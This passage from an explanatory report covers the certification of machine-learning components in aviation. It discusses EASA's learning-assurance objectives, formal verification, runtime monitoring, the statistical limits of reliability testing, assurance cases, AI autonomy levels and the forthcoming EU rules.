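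Each neuron whose total could be positive or negative can double the number of cases to check. Twenty such neurons can give about a million cases, and 300 can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical tools avoid checking most of them one by one.

The MLEAP Consortium describes several types of tool. Solvers turn the network's calculations into constraints and, for some architectures, can always reach a definite answer given enough time. Abstract interpretation, which includes interval bounds, can handle larger networks but is sometimes inconclusive. Reachability analysis combines the network with a model of the aircraft to calculate which situations the aircraft could get into over time.

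### Verifying aviation networks

ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system, was an early test case for these tools. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University verified properties of 45 networks built to replace the system's large tables. Each network had five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights, far fewer than a large image network. One property was that a network should not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

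Verification has also found unintended behaviour. Cofer (2023), of Collins Aerospace, reports that researchers used a tool called Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They found that the network always turned its aircraft away, as intended, when two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. EASA first addresses this technique in the proposed Issue 03.

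*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* describes a study that used another tool, Venus, to analyse two Boeing systems. Venus identified conditions for safe operation or produced counterexamples where safety could not be guaranteed.

EASA and Collins Aerospace chose a less urgent application for their ForMuLA project, a deep-learning model that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. The project used formal and statistical methods to check the quality of the data and the model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA concluded that formal methods can support several key objectives, but that the tools need further development to handle models with many inputs. The project shows that the methods can help with an industrial model, but it provides little evidence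 about whether they would work for a large camera network.

Engineers can also verify properties other than stability. Ducoffe lists partial monotonicity as a requirement for surrogate models, meaning that the output must move in only one direction as a particular input rises. Urban uses abstract interpretation in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* to analyse models that estimate the distance an aircraft needs to stop. A sensible requirement for such a model is that a higher landing speed should never reduce the estimated distance. To check this, a tool has to compare the outputs for two inputs, which makes the calculation larger.

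### Why most proofs are local

According to the MLEAP Consortium, engineers can mostly verify stability and robustness only around particular inputs, except for some models with few inputs. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024), who studied surrogate models, write that adversarial attacks can find counterexamples but can't guarantee that none remain, while formal methods can give guarantees for small disturbances.

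If a component has five numerical inputs, engineers may be able to cover its whole ODD. Dividing each input's range into ten bins gives a grid of 100,000 cells. At one second per cell, a computer would finish in about 28 hours, although difficult cells could take much longer.

Images are harder, partly because of computing time, but also because nobody has a formula that describes every possible image of a runway. Without one, engineers can't tell the tool which inputs to check. They can instead define a region around one photograph by letting each pixel's brightness change by up to 1%. This region includes slight sensor noise, but not the same runway seen from a metre to the left, because a small camera movement can turn a black pixel white at the edge of a runway marking. Engineers can repeat the proof around 10,000 photographs, but most possible images will still lie outside these regions.

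A stable output can still be wrong. If the network places the runway 8 pixels from its true position, and engineers prove that noise can't move the output by more than 2 pixels, the error could reach 10 pixels.

Because each kind of method has gaps, the MLEAP Consortium recommends combining them. This table condenses its assessment:

| Task | Trials and expert review | Statistical tests | Formal methods |
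|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained or inference model | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Exploring corner cases | Only specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | With statistical tests |
| Finding which inputs affect an output | Expert judgement | Not suitable | With expert review |
| Finding which situations a system can reach | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |

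The consortium calls this an "a priori" assessment, so the entries are informed judgements, not measured success rates. It also ran experiments on its three aviation uses and on open-source examples from the space, automotive and healthcare sectors. It concluded that applicants can apply EASA's stability and robustness requirements in practice. But most formal verification tools are still academic, and only a few industrial ones are emerging. For the runway network, a realistic plan would be to run statistical tests across the ODD and use formal proofs around selected difficult images.

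### Explanations for engineers and pilots

EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make a complex model transparent enough, so it adds objectives on explainability. The development objectives serve people such as engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. The applicant identifies these people and their expertise (EXP-01), works out what they need to understand (EXP-02), and chooses explanation methods (EXP-03). At a minimum, the explanations should clarify the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour.

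Some methods explain a model in general, for example by generating the image that activates a particular neuron most strongly. Others explain a single output. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced the reported runway position, and a local approximation replaces the network around one input with a simpler model that people can understand.

Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations that help them decide whether to rely on an output. A pilot at 200 feet has no time to study a saliency map, but could use a message such as "runway position unreliable: low sun". EASA's operational objectives (EXP-10 to EXP-17) require explanations to be clear, relevant, valid, timely and suitably detailed.

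The right time for an explanation depends on the situation. EASA says a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before doing so, because lowering it affects the aircraft's performance. In an emergency, the explanation may be more useful afterwards. EASA expects no new kind of explanation from systems that only enhance the information pilots already use (Level 1A), but new kinds become necessary when a system helps people make decisions (Level 1B) or shares tasks with them (Level 2).

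### Can explanations reveal unintended behaviour?

Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, which has a cone-shaped rotor pylon. The resemblance plausibly explains the mistake, and engineers could respond by adding traffic cones to the training data. But an ordinary test could have revealed the mistake, and an engineer could have guessed the cause by comparing the two objects. The case is therefore weak evidence that explanation methods can find such problems before an error occurs.

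Saliency maps can also be misleading. If a map highlights the runway markings, the network may have learned to recognise them, or it may only be responding to bright lines on a dark surface. The applicant can test a saliency method by replacing the network's weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the image more than what the network has learned. Some published methods have failed this test.

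EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and expects it to change with further research. But it also says that development explainability reinforces the evidence that a model has no unintended function. On current evidence, an applicant should not rely heavily on explanations to show this.

The Boeing counterexample is stronger evidence because engineers can run the network in the same situation and see that it fails to turn. But researchers could find it only because they had specified that the aircraft should turn away. A saliency map might draw attention to something nobody had specified, such as a canal beside the runway, so explanations are most useful for suggesting new tests.

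### Monitoring inputs and outputs

In service, the system must be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution (EXP-05). Checking a range is often simple. If the ODD has a minimum visibility of 2 km, the system can issue a warning when a sensor measures 1.5 km. A change in distribution, such as a rise in dusk landings, can be detected only over time, because each image may still be within the allowed ranges.

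Range checks can't detect novelties such as the orange wildfire smoke, but an out-of-distribution detector may be able to. One kind measures how far an image is from the training images in the network's internal representation and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also causes more false alarms.

Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. A detector catches 95% of these images but also raises an alarm on 2% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 images:

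| | Number of images | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 1,998 |

About 95% of the alarms would be false. At six images a second, a two-minute approach has 720 images and would produce about 14 false alarms on average, so pilots would soon learn to ignore them. The system could wait for five alarms in a row, but this would delay a genuine warning by most of a second. It might not remove all the false alarms either, because successive images are similar. EASA sets no target for either rate in its monitoring objectives, so applicants have to propose rates and justify them.

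The system must also be able to monitor its outputs (EXP-06). An aircraft approaching at 70 metres a second travels about 12 metres between images, so a runway position that suddenly moves by 200 metres is almost certainly wrong. Comparing successive positions would not detect a network that consistently mistakes a canal for the runway. The system would need an independent source, such as satellite navigation, to catch that error.

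Finally, the system must report a confidence level for the model's output (EXP-04) and monitor whether that level is high enough (EXP-07). The confidence level is useful only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, outputs reported with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. Confidence levels that are well calibrated on ordinary images may not be on unfamiliar ones, so a confidence check can't replace the input monitor.

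### Switching to a conventional function

When a monitor detects a problem, someone or something has to take over, such as a pilot or a conventional function approved under the older standards. For the runway camera, the crew could switch to the airport's instrument landing system or abandon the landing. EASA requires training and procedures for the people using the system (EXP-18), and timely information about unsafe operating conditions (EXP-19).

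The replacement must work in the conditions that caused the problem. A second camera would be little help in fog, and not every airport has an instrument landing system. The takeover must also be quick. On a three-degree approach at 70 metres a second, the aircraft descends about 3.7 metres every second. If detecting the problem and responding take five seconds, the aircraft loses about 18 metres of height.

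A monitor reduces the failure rate only if it catches the errors the network makes in service. Suppose the network gives a dangerously wrong position on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor catches 95% of those errors. One approach in 20,000 would then have an undetected error. But if engineers measured the 95% on artificially blurred images, the monitor might perform much worse when the network mistakes a canal for a runway. A monitor trained on the same images as the network may also fail in the same situations. Simple checks and independent sensors are therefore valuable, even if a trained monitor catches more errors in development.

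Where these measures still leave some risk, EASA has a separate provision for reducing it.

### Recording data

EASA requires the applicant to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight (EXP-09). The data must include the monitors' outputs (EXP-08). Recording should begin by the time the system starts operating and continue at least until it stops.

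An airline can use the data to monitor everyday safety, as it already does with other flight data. The applicant can look for gradual changes, such as the increase in dusk landings, and check whether the model's performance still matches the original evidence. For both purposes, the records should show when a deviation occurred, how severe it was, and which inputs and outputs led up to it. Accident investigators need to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the system's interactions with the crew, so the aircraft needs crash-resistant memory that keeps its contents without power.

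Recording images from a 12-megapixel camera at three bytes per pixel and six images a second takes 216 megabytes of storage a second, or about 130 gigabytes for a ten-minute approach. The applicant could compress the images, but investigators may then be unable to reproduce an error that depended on fine detail. Saving full images only when a monitor raises an alarm would use less storage, but would leave no full images of the failures that the monitor missed.

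## Why good test results alone are not accepted

Under Issue 02, EASA asks for both test results and process evidence, meaning records of how the applicant specified, trained, checked and controlled the component. Without these records, even excellent test results for a runway network would not be enough. EASA describes the aim as "opening the 'AI black box' as much as practicable", where a black box is a component that people can judge only by its inputs and outputs.

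EASA will not approve a model on test scores alone, but it does not require applicants to understand how the model computes its answers. An applicant can document the images, random seeds and tests without knowing what any neuron detects.

EASA does not accept good test results alone because opaque models are harder to verify than software built from rules. An older argument, based on the statistics of rare failures, also applies to conventional software.

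### How long a test would have to last

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in any hour, and the hours are independent. The probability that it gets through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need a test so long that a system with a rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of passing it:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

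The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the same reasoning to set how far a car must drive without a hazardous event, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

For large aeroplanes, the usual limits per flight hour are 10⁻⁵ for failures with major effects, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. The last column of the table assumes that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year.

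| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running nonstop | 100 aircraft in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |

These figures assume that the system never fails during the test. If it fails once, supporting the same claim takes about 4.7/p hours of testing. If engineers then correct the fault, they have a new program and, strictly, must restart the test.

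In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long engineers would have to test a system to see a single failure. Their example had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every ten billion hours on average. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies.

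Reliability growth models predict the failure rate of a corrected program from the faults found so far. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the required rate, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Such a trend is even less trustworthy for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one fault can change all the weights and introduce new ones.

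Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. For someone with no other knowledge of a system that has run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another s hours without one is t/(t + s), or 50% when s equals t. After a perfect test of 300,000 hours, a fleet that then flew 3 million hours would have a 9% chance of avoiding a failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

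### Simulation, spare versions and service history

Computers are much faster than they were in 1993. If a simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time, 1,000 machines could simulate 3 billion hours in about four months. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had already simulated more than 10 billion miles of driving, compared with some 20 million on public roads. Butler and Finelli objected that someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, but a simulator stores the position of the runway it drew, so a program can check each answer against it.

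The harder problem is that a simulator can't reveal failures caused by conditions it leaves out. Suppose ice crystals on the lens make the runway network fail once in 10 million hours, but nobody modelled them. The simulated test would show no such failures however long it ran, while the real failure rate would be at least 10⁻⁷ per hour. To show that all such omissions together cause fewer than one failure in a billion hours, engineers would again need real flights. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) makes the related case that simulated tests of driverless cars need a statistical argument connecting them to real driving, and that neither selected scenarios nor accumulated mileage is always the better test.

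Another reply is to combine several imperfect systems. In Butler and Finelli's example, three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs, or 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second. If their failures are correlated, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. Networks trained on the same images seem at least as likely to fail together.

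Testing can't easily show whether two versions of a component fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million. After 100 years of testing, engineers would probably have seen no joint failure, and might conclude that the joint rate was one in 10 billion hours, as it would be if the failures were independent.

Service history is more promising for the less critical functions. A hundred aircraft could carry the runway network for a year with its output disconnected to collect the 300,000 hours that a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour requires. But the network would have to stay unchanged, the conditions would have to match those of later use, and someone would have to check its answers.

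The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a driverless car whose safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" could equally mean four missed dangers. They found that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to be cautious. The monitor's interventions also remove some of the evidence, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct whether it would otherwise have crashed.

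Bishop and colleagues, whose work Salako and Muhammad review, propose expanding a fleet in stages as it builds a record of safe operation. This limits the harm from an early mistake, but the fleet still has to complete the required operating hours.

### Counting what engineers already know

The 3/p rule leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates the prior with the test results. But when failures are rare, the resulting estimate depends largely on the choice of prior, and engineers can seldom justify a whole distribution.

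Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. Engineers state only that, with probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than some strict target ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this belief and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. When the test has no failures, that prior places the good systems exactly at ε and the bad ones just above the limit p:

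confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table shows the test needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, with a target ε of 10⁻⁶.

| Belief before the test that the target is met (θ) | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

Here 95% is the probability that the rate is below the limit, whereas in the 3/p rule it described how unlikely a bad system was to pass the test. Strong prior evidence greatly reduces the testing needed, but engineers who are 95% sure before testing have already assumed their conclusion. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ and a target of 10⁻¹⁰, every figure is 10,000 times larger, so a team that was 90% sure beforehand would still need 830 million hours of testing.

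With an 80% prior, and if no system can do better than 10⁻¹⁰, a single failure lengthens the test from 173,000 hours to about 1.3 million. The most pessimistic prior is now one under which a good system would almost never fail, so the failure is strong evidence that the system is bad.

Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify. Process evidence could enter their calculation through θ, which they suggest basing on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults. Hardly anyone has the service records to estimate that fraction for models developed under learning assurance. Zhao and colleagues point instead to simple safety subsystems built without machine learning, where engineers can use conventional methods to assess the development.

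### Does process evidence prove any more?

A critic can use the statistical argument against EASA too, because if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by testing, nobody can demonstrate that a development process achieves it either. No formula converts a list of completed objectives into a failure rate. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures taken during development, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason, which is that available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Butler and Finelli agree with the critic, arguing that experiments can compare development methods on programs that fail fairly often, but not on programs that almost never fail.

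Aviation's safety record only partly supports requiring process evidence as well as good test results. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* attributes the record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and the management of risks in service, so nobody can tell how much process evidence contributed. The record also comes from software written by people rather than learned from data.

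Test results mean little without some of the records of how the network was developed. Suppose a network fails on 1% of 10,000 test images. The true failure rate could be far higher if half of those images were also in the training set, if the developers tried 200 networks on them and kept the best, or if the aircraft carries a later version of the network. Only the records can rule these out. They can also expose errors shared by the training and test data, such as consistently misplaced labels. An authority that relied entirely on tests would therefore still need much of what EASA asks for on data and configuration management.

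This defence is weaker for other objectives. Training the network with ten different seeds shows how repeatable the process is, but shows little about the frozen network in the aircraft. EASA justifies such objectives by engineering judgement, and the critic is right that nobody has measured how they affect safety.

### Assurance cases and the Overarching Properties

Some engineers would replace fixed process objectives with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For the runway network, the top claim might be that it will not mislead the crew on an approach. To support this, the applicant would claim that the network is accurate enough inside its ODD, that a monitor catches images from outside it, and that the crew has time to respond, and would back each claim with tests or analysis. The applicant chooses the evidence,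 and reviewers look for gaps in the argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, takes this approach. So does Assurance 2.0, which Salako and Muhammad describe as requiring explicit treatment of "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false.

The Overarching Properties, developed with FAA sponsorship in the 2010s, are a more compact alternative for aviation. The applicant has to show three properties, as Holloway of NASA explains in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019):

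- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want from the system.
- Correctness: the implementation matches the defined behaviour in foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Supporters of both approaches argue that fixed objectives preserve the assumptions of the people who wrote them. Structural coverage, for example, helps to find stray code in a gear-warning program but is useless for a neural network. An applicant arguing from goals could use a different measure.

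But the same difficulties arise when making this argument for a neural network. Engineers can show innocuity in a conventional program by finding the unneeded code and checking that it does no harm, but they cannot identify which of a network's weights the runway task does not need. They also cannot fully define the behaviour they want, because nobody can list every image of a runway.

Assurance cases can also be seriously flawed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the fire hazard. A fixed list at least makes applicants answer questions they would not have chosen.

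The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. EASA sets the objectives but often leaves the method open, as it does for generalisation bounds. The FAA doubts that a single guideline with one type of evidence would suit every AI application. An assurance case built on EASA's objectives would combine a minimum list of objectives with an explanation of why each one matters, which seems better than either alone.

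### Models that someone else trained

EASA asks for less when the applicant uses a commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) model, which a supplier has already trained. Issue 02 also mentions open-source models but does not extend this relief to them. The applicant first assesses the impact of reusing the model (RU-01), including whether its intended behaviour, ODD and performance suit the new use, whether the licence allows that use, and whether the documentation is adequate for the assurance level. The applicant then analyses the model's functions against the constituent's requirements (RU-02), and identifies and deactivates any unused functions (RU-03).

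The requirements for training (LM-02) do not apply because training is already complete. The applicant can take credit from the supplier's documentation for LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11, which cover the training environment, generalisation bounds, training records, optimisation, bias and variance, and the stability of the learning algorithm. If the documentation is insufficient, these objectives apply to the applicant.

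The applicant still has to collect a test set that meets its own data quality requirements. If the model has to be converted for the aircraft's computer, the applicant verifies the trained model first (LM-09, LM-10 and LM-12 to LM-15). If the supplier delivers a version already verified on a target platform, those objectives no longer apply, but the applicant still tests the inference model's performance, stability and robustness (IMP-08 to IMP-10).

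Issue 02 comes closest to accepting a black box when the applicant uses a model built by someone else. The applicant knows such a model mainly from running its own tests and reading the supplier's records, which it may be unable to check. A supplier that built the model for online photo albums, for example, had little reason to keep records to aviation standards.

The relief ends if the applicant trains the model further, which EASA calls transfer learning. All the objectives from LM-01 to LM-15 then apply, along with the data objectives for the new training. But the early layers usually keep what they learned from the original data, and Issue 02 does not make clear how far the applicant must account for those data.

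### The provision for residual risk

EASA also expects that some applicants will be unable to understand their model's inner workings well enough. Once an applicant has planned all its other activities, it decides whether those activities sufficiently cover the learning assurance and explainability objectives (SRM-01). If they do not, the applicant adds another layer of protection, which EASA calls safety risk mitigation (SRM-02). This could be a monitor that disables the model and hands over to a conventional backup, or a switch that lets the crew turn off a distracting function.

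The provision can make up for partial coverage of those two groups of objectives, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics-based assessment. EASA expects more mitigation where a system is more critical or has more authority, and takes relevant service experience into account. The applicant may also have to show that the protection is independent of the model, which would raise Butler and Finelli's problem of joint failures again.

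EASA does not state how much of learning assurance an applicant may leave out. Gaps in the model's records matter less if the backup can handle every dangerous output, because the safety argument then rests mostly on the backup. They matter a great deal if the crew depends on the model because the backup does not work in fog.

For the longer term, EASA mentions the idea of licensing an AI-based agent, by analogy with pilots. Authorities approve pilots after training, examinations and supervised flying, without examining how their brains work. But examiners know from long experience how people who pass such tests go on to perform and what mistakes they make, and they have no such experience with neural networks.

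### A model with undisclosed training data

A foundation model is a large model that a company trains on broad data for others to adapt to many tasks. Issue 02 has no specific rule for an applicant who wants to use one to find runways when the supplier will not reveal its training data. Large language models are outside its present scope, though EASA plans to cover them later. An image model might qualify as commercial off-the-shelf (COTS), but the applicant would probably have difficulty meeting some of the reuse objectives.

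Performance would be the easiest part to show. The applicant could freeze the model, photograph new approaches after its release and measure how often the model fails on them. The training data cannot include those photographs, and a bound on the failure rate from a held-out test set does not depend on how the model was trained. An older public test set would be much weaker evidence, because the supplier may have trained on it.

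But the applicant could not calculate the generalisation gap as EASA defines it, because that requires the error on the training data. It could not examine the original labels or find out whether the training data included a snow-covered runway. It also could not repeat the training to measure variance or stability. If the supplier withheld the relevant documents, LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11 would still apply, but the applicant would have no means of meeting several of them.

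Deactivating unused functions would also be awkward. The applicant could block every output except a runway position, but the weights that also recognise cats and street signs would remain and might still influence that position.

The remaining option would be the provision for residual risk. An applicant with good results on new images and an independent conventional backup might persuade EASA that the objectives it has not covered do not matter for a function within EASA's current criticality limits. For a more demanding function, the applicant would probably need a supplier willing to show EASA the training records in confidence, or a model whose data are public.

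## What EASA will approve now, and the rules it is drafting

EASA requires more evidence from some applicants than from others, and it will not yet accept some applications regardless of the evidence. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA says the effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. An applicant therefore rates its system on two scales, criticality and how much authority the AI has.

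### Criticality and AI level

Criticality depends on the harm a failure could cause. The scale for aircraft is the DAL. Air traffic services often use the software assurance level (SWAL), which runs from 1 (most critical) to 4.

The AI level depends on how much people leave to the system. The table shows where different uses of the runway camera would probably fall. Level 0 appears in EASA's 2026 material but not in Issue 02.

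| AI level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information without dealing with an end user or influencing a decision | Sorts recorded images after landing |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Outlines the runway on a display |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Recommends abandoning the approach |
| 2A | Acts under a person's oversight to help with that person's goal | Steers along an approach the pilot selected |
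| 2B | Shares a goal with a person and communicates about it | Works out a new approach with the pilot and flies part of it |
| 3A | Has full authority, with a person as a safeguard | Lands a cargo aircraft while someone on the ground waits for alerts |
| 3B | Has full authority without supervision | Lands the same aircraft alone |

At Level 1 a person makes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions, but the person can override it at any time and remains accountable. EASA considers that Levels 1 and 2 do not change current accountability arrangements, but guidance for Level 3 will have to address them.

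A system's AI level does not determine its criticality. If an airliner's crew relied on the outlined runway to land in fog, a wrong outline could be hazardous even though the system is only Level 1A. A small drone surveying empty fields without supervision would be Level 3B, but its failure might harm nobody.

For low-criticality applications, EASA may relax the rule on keeping test data separate from training data (DM-06). Suppose the runway network fails on 0.5% of its training images and 2% of new ones. If a fifth of the test images were also in the training set, the measured failure rate would be 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 2% = 1.7%. That is 0.3 percentage points below the rate on new images, which may not matter for a display that the crew uses only in clear weather. At a higher assurance level, the applicant would have to replace the shared images.

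Every applicant has to complete the full initial analysis, including the safety, security and ethics assessments. Higher AI levels add further objectives, such as those at Level 2 on how people and AI share tasks.

### The present limits

For supervised learning, EASA will not initially accept applications whose AI/ML constituents contain items at IDAL A or B. In air traffic services, it excludes SWAL 1 and 2, or levels 1 to 3 on an alternative scale called AL. For unsupervised learning, it accepts only IDAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5.

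EASA says there is little operational experience with its guidance, and that no methods exist yet for meeting some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. Methods for unsupervised learning are even less mature. EASA hopes to take some of the missing methods from research and from the joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists that standard as an unpublished draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

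The statistics of testing support a similar limit, although EASA does not give them as a reason. At level C, a hundred aircraft could fly enough failure-free hours in about a year for an authority to check from service records whether learning assurance worked. At level B, the same fleet would need a century, so the authority would have to rely on the learning assurance process for much longer.

Existing guidance sometimes lets engineers give an item a lower level than the function it serves, because another, independent item would also have to fail. For example, they might split a level B function between two independent items at level C. EASA does not allow this reduction for items within AI/ML constituents, so applicants cannot use it to get around the limit. A conventional backup can help compensate for gaps in the training records, under the provision for residual risk, but it cannot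 lower an item in the constituent from level B to level C.

EASA excludes online learning, where a model keeps learning in service, at every level. The test results, bounds and conversion checks all apply to one frozen set of weights. If the runway network adjusted its weights after every landing, the aircraft would soon be carrying a network that nobody had tested, and two aircraft of the same type could carry different networks. A developer can still retrain the network on the ground and submit the new version as a controlled change.

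### How a concept paper gains force

Issue 02 is not law, EASA says it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", and following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item (CRI), a document that records how EASA and an applicant will settle a question in a particular project. Once an objective is in a project's CRI, the applicant has to meet it or persuade EASA to accept an alternative, even though no regulation contains it.

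Authorities can also write a special condition, an extra requirement for a product with novel features that existing rules do not properly cover. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has drafted one for machine learning that draws on EASA's framework. The CAA found two paragraphs of CS-23, the certification specifications for small aeroplanes, inadequate for such systems.

Setting requirements project by project lets an authority adjust them as it learns. But manufacturers have to invest in data and training before they know exactly what the authority will require, and two companies with similar runway cameras could face different conditions.

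### NPA 2025-07

EASA is writing general rules in rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. EASA must first develop a common framework with supporting methods and guidance, and then adapt the rules for individual areas of aviation. The list of regulations and frameworks to amend has 17 entries, ranging from aircraft design and drones to air traffic controller licensing.

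EASA published the common framework for comment on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), lists three kinds of text: detailed specifications, which set out what an applicant must achieve; acceptable means of compliance, which describe ways to achieve it; and guidance material, which helps people interpret both. An applicant can normally propose another method, but must show that it achieves the same result.

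The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The group that helped develop it included the FAA, Amazon, Thales, Boeing and the training company CAE, as Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports. Several of these companies could have to comply with the rules, so they had reason to make them workable and to keep them light.

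The provisions on learning assurance are close to those of Issue 02. As EASA describes them in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, they cover the same topics, including the operational domain, data sets, robustness and monitoring in service.

EASA also told Halldale that the proposal sets boundaries by "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and ruling out continuous learning in safety-related ones. Both restrictions in Issue 02 therefore carry over in principle. The statement does not specify the permitted criticality levels, so Issue 02 remains the clearest guide to that limit.

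The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, objects to part of this approach. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. Level 2 conflicts with that position because it allows a system to choose and carry out actions under a pilot's oversight. The ECA also considers a system unsuitable if nobody can understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, that would exclude most deep networks, however well the applicant documents their training.

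Pilots have an interest in keeping their authority, but the association's concern about oversight is reasonable. EASA itself says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. If a runway network steers the aircraft off course at 100 feet, a pilot who is allowed to override it may have too little time to notice the error and respond. EASA's answer is to require a workable human role, including training, alerts and a means of recovery. Whether that satisfies the pilots will depend on how strictly authorities test the role in realistic conditions.

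The association also wants companies to get pilots' collective consent before using their data, and to compensate them for any commercial benefit. Recordings from airline flights are an obvious source of images that reflect the mix of conditions in real operations. If pilots refused consent, an applicant would have to rely more on its own survey flights, which might include fewer of the conditions airlines encounter.

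### The link to the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2. These requirements mostly do not apply to aircraft directly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that future rules on AI safety components in airworthiness, air traffic management and drones must take Section 2 into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Section 2, but it also wants a framework it can extend to other areas, such as aerodromes.

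Most of the requirements have a rough counterpart in Issue 02:

| AI Act, Chapter III, Section 2 | Closest counterpart in Issue 02 |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Safety assessment and safety risk mitigation |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Data quality requirements and DM objectives |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Plans, model descriptions and training records |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Recording data in operation (EXP-09) |
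| Transparency (Article 13) | Explanations for users (EXP-10 to EXP-17) |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | AI levels and human-factors objectives |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Performance, stability and robustness tests, and information security |

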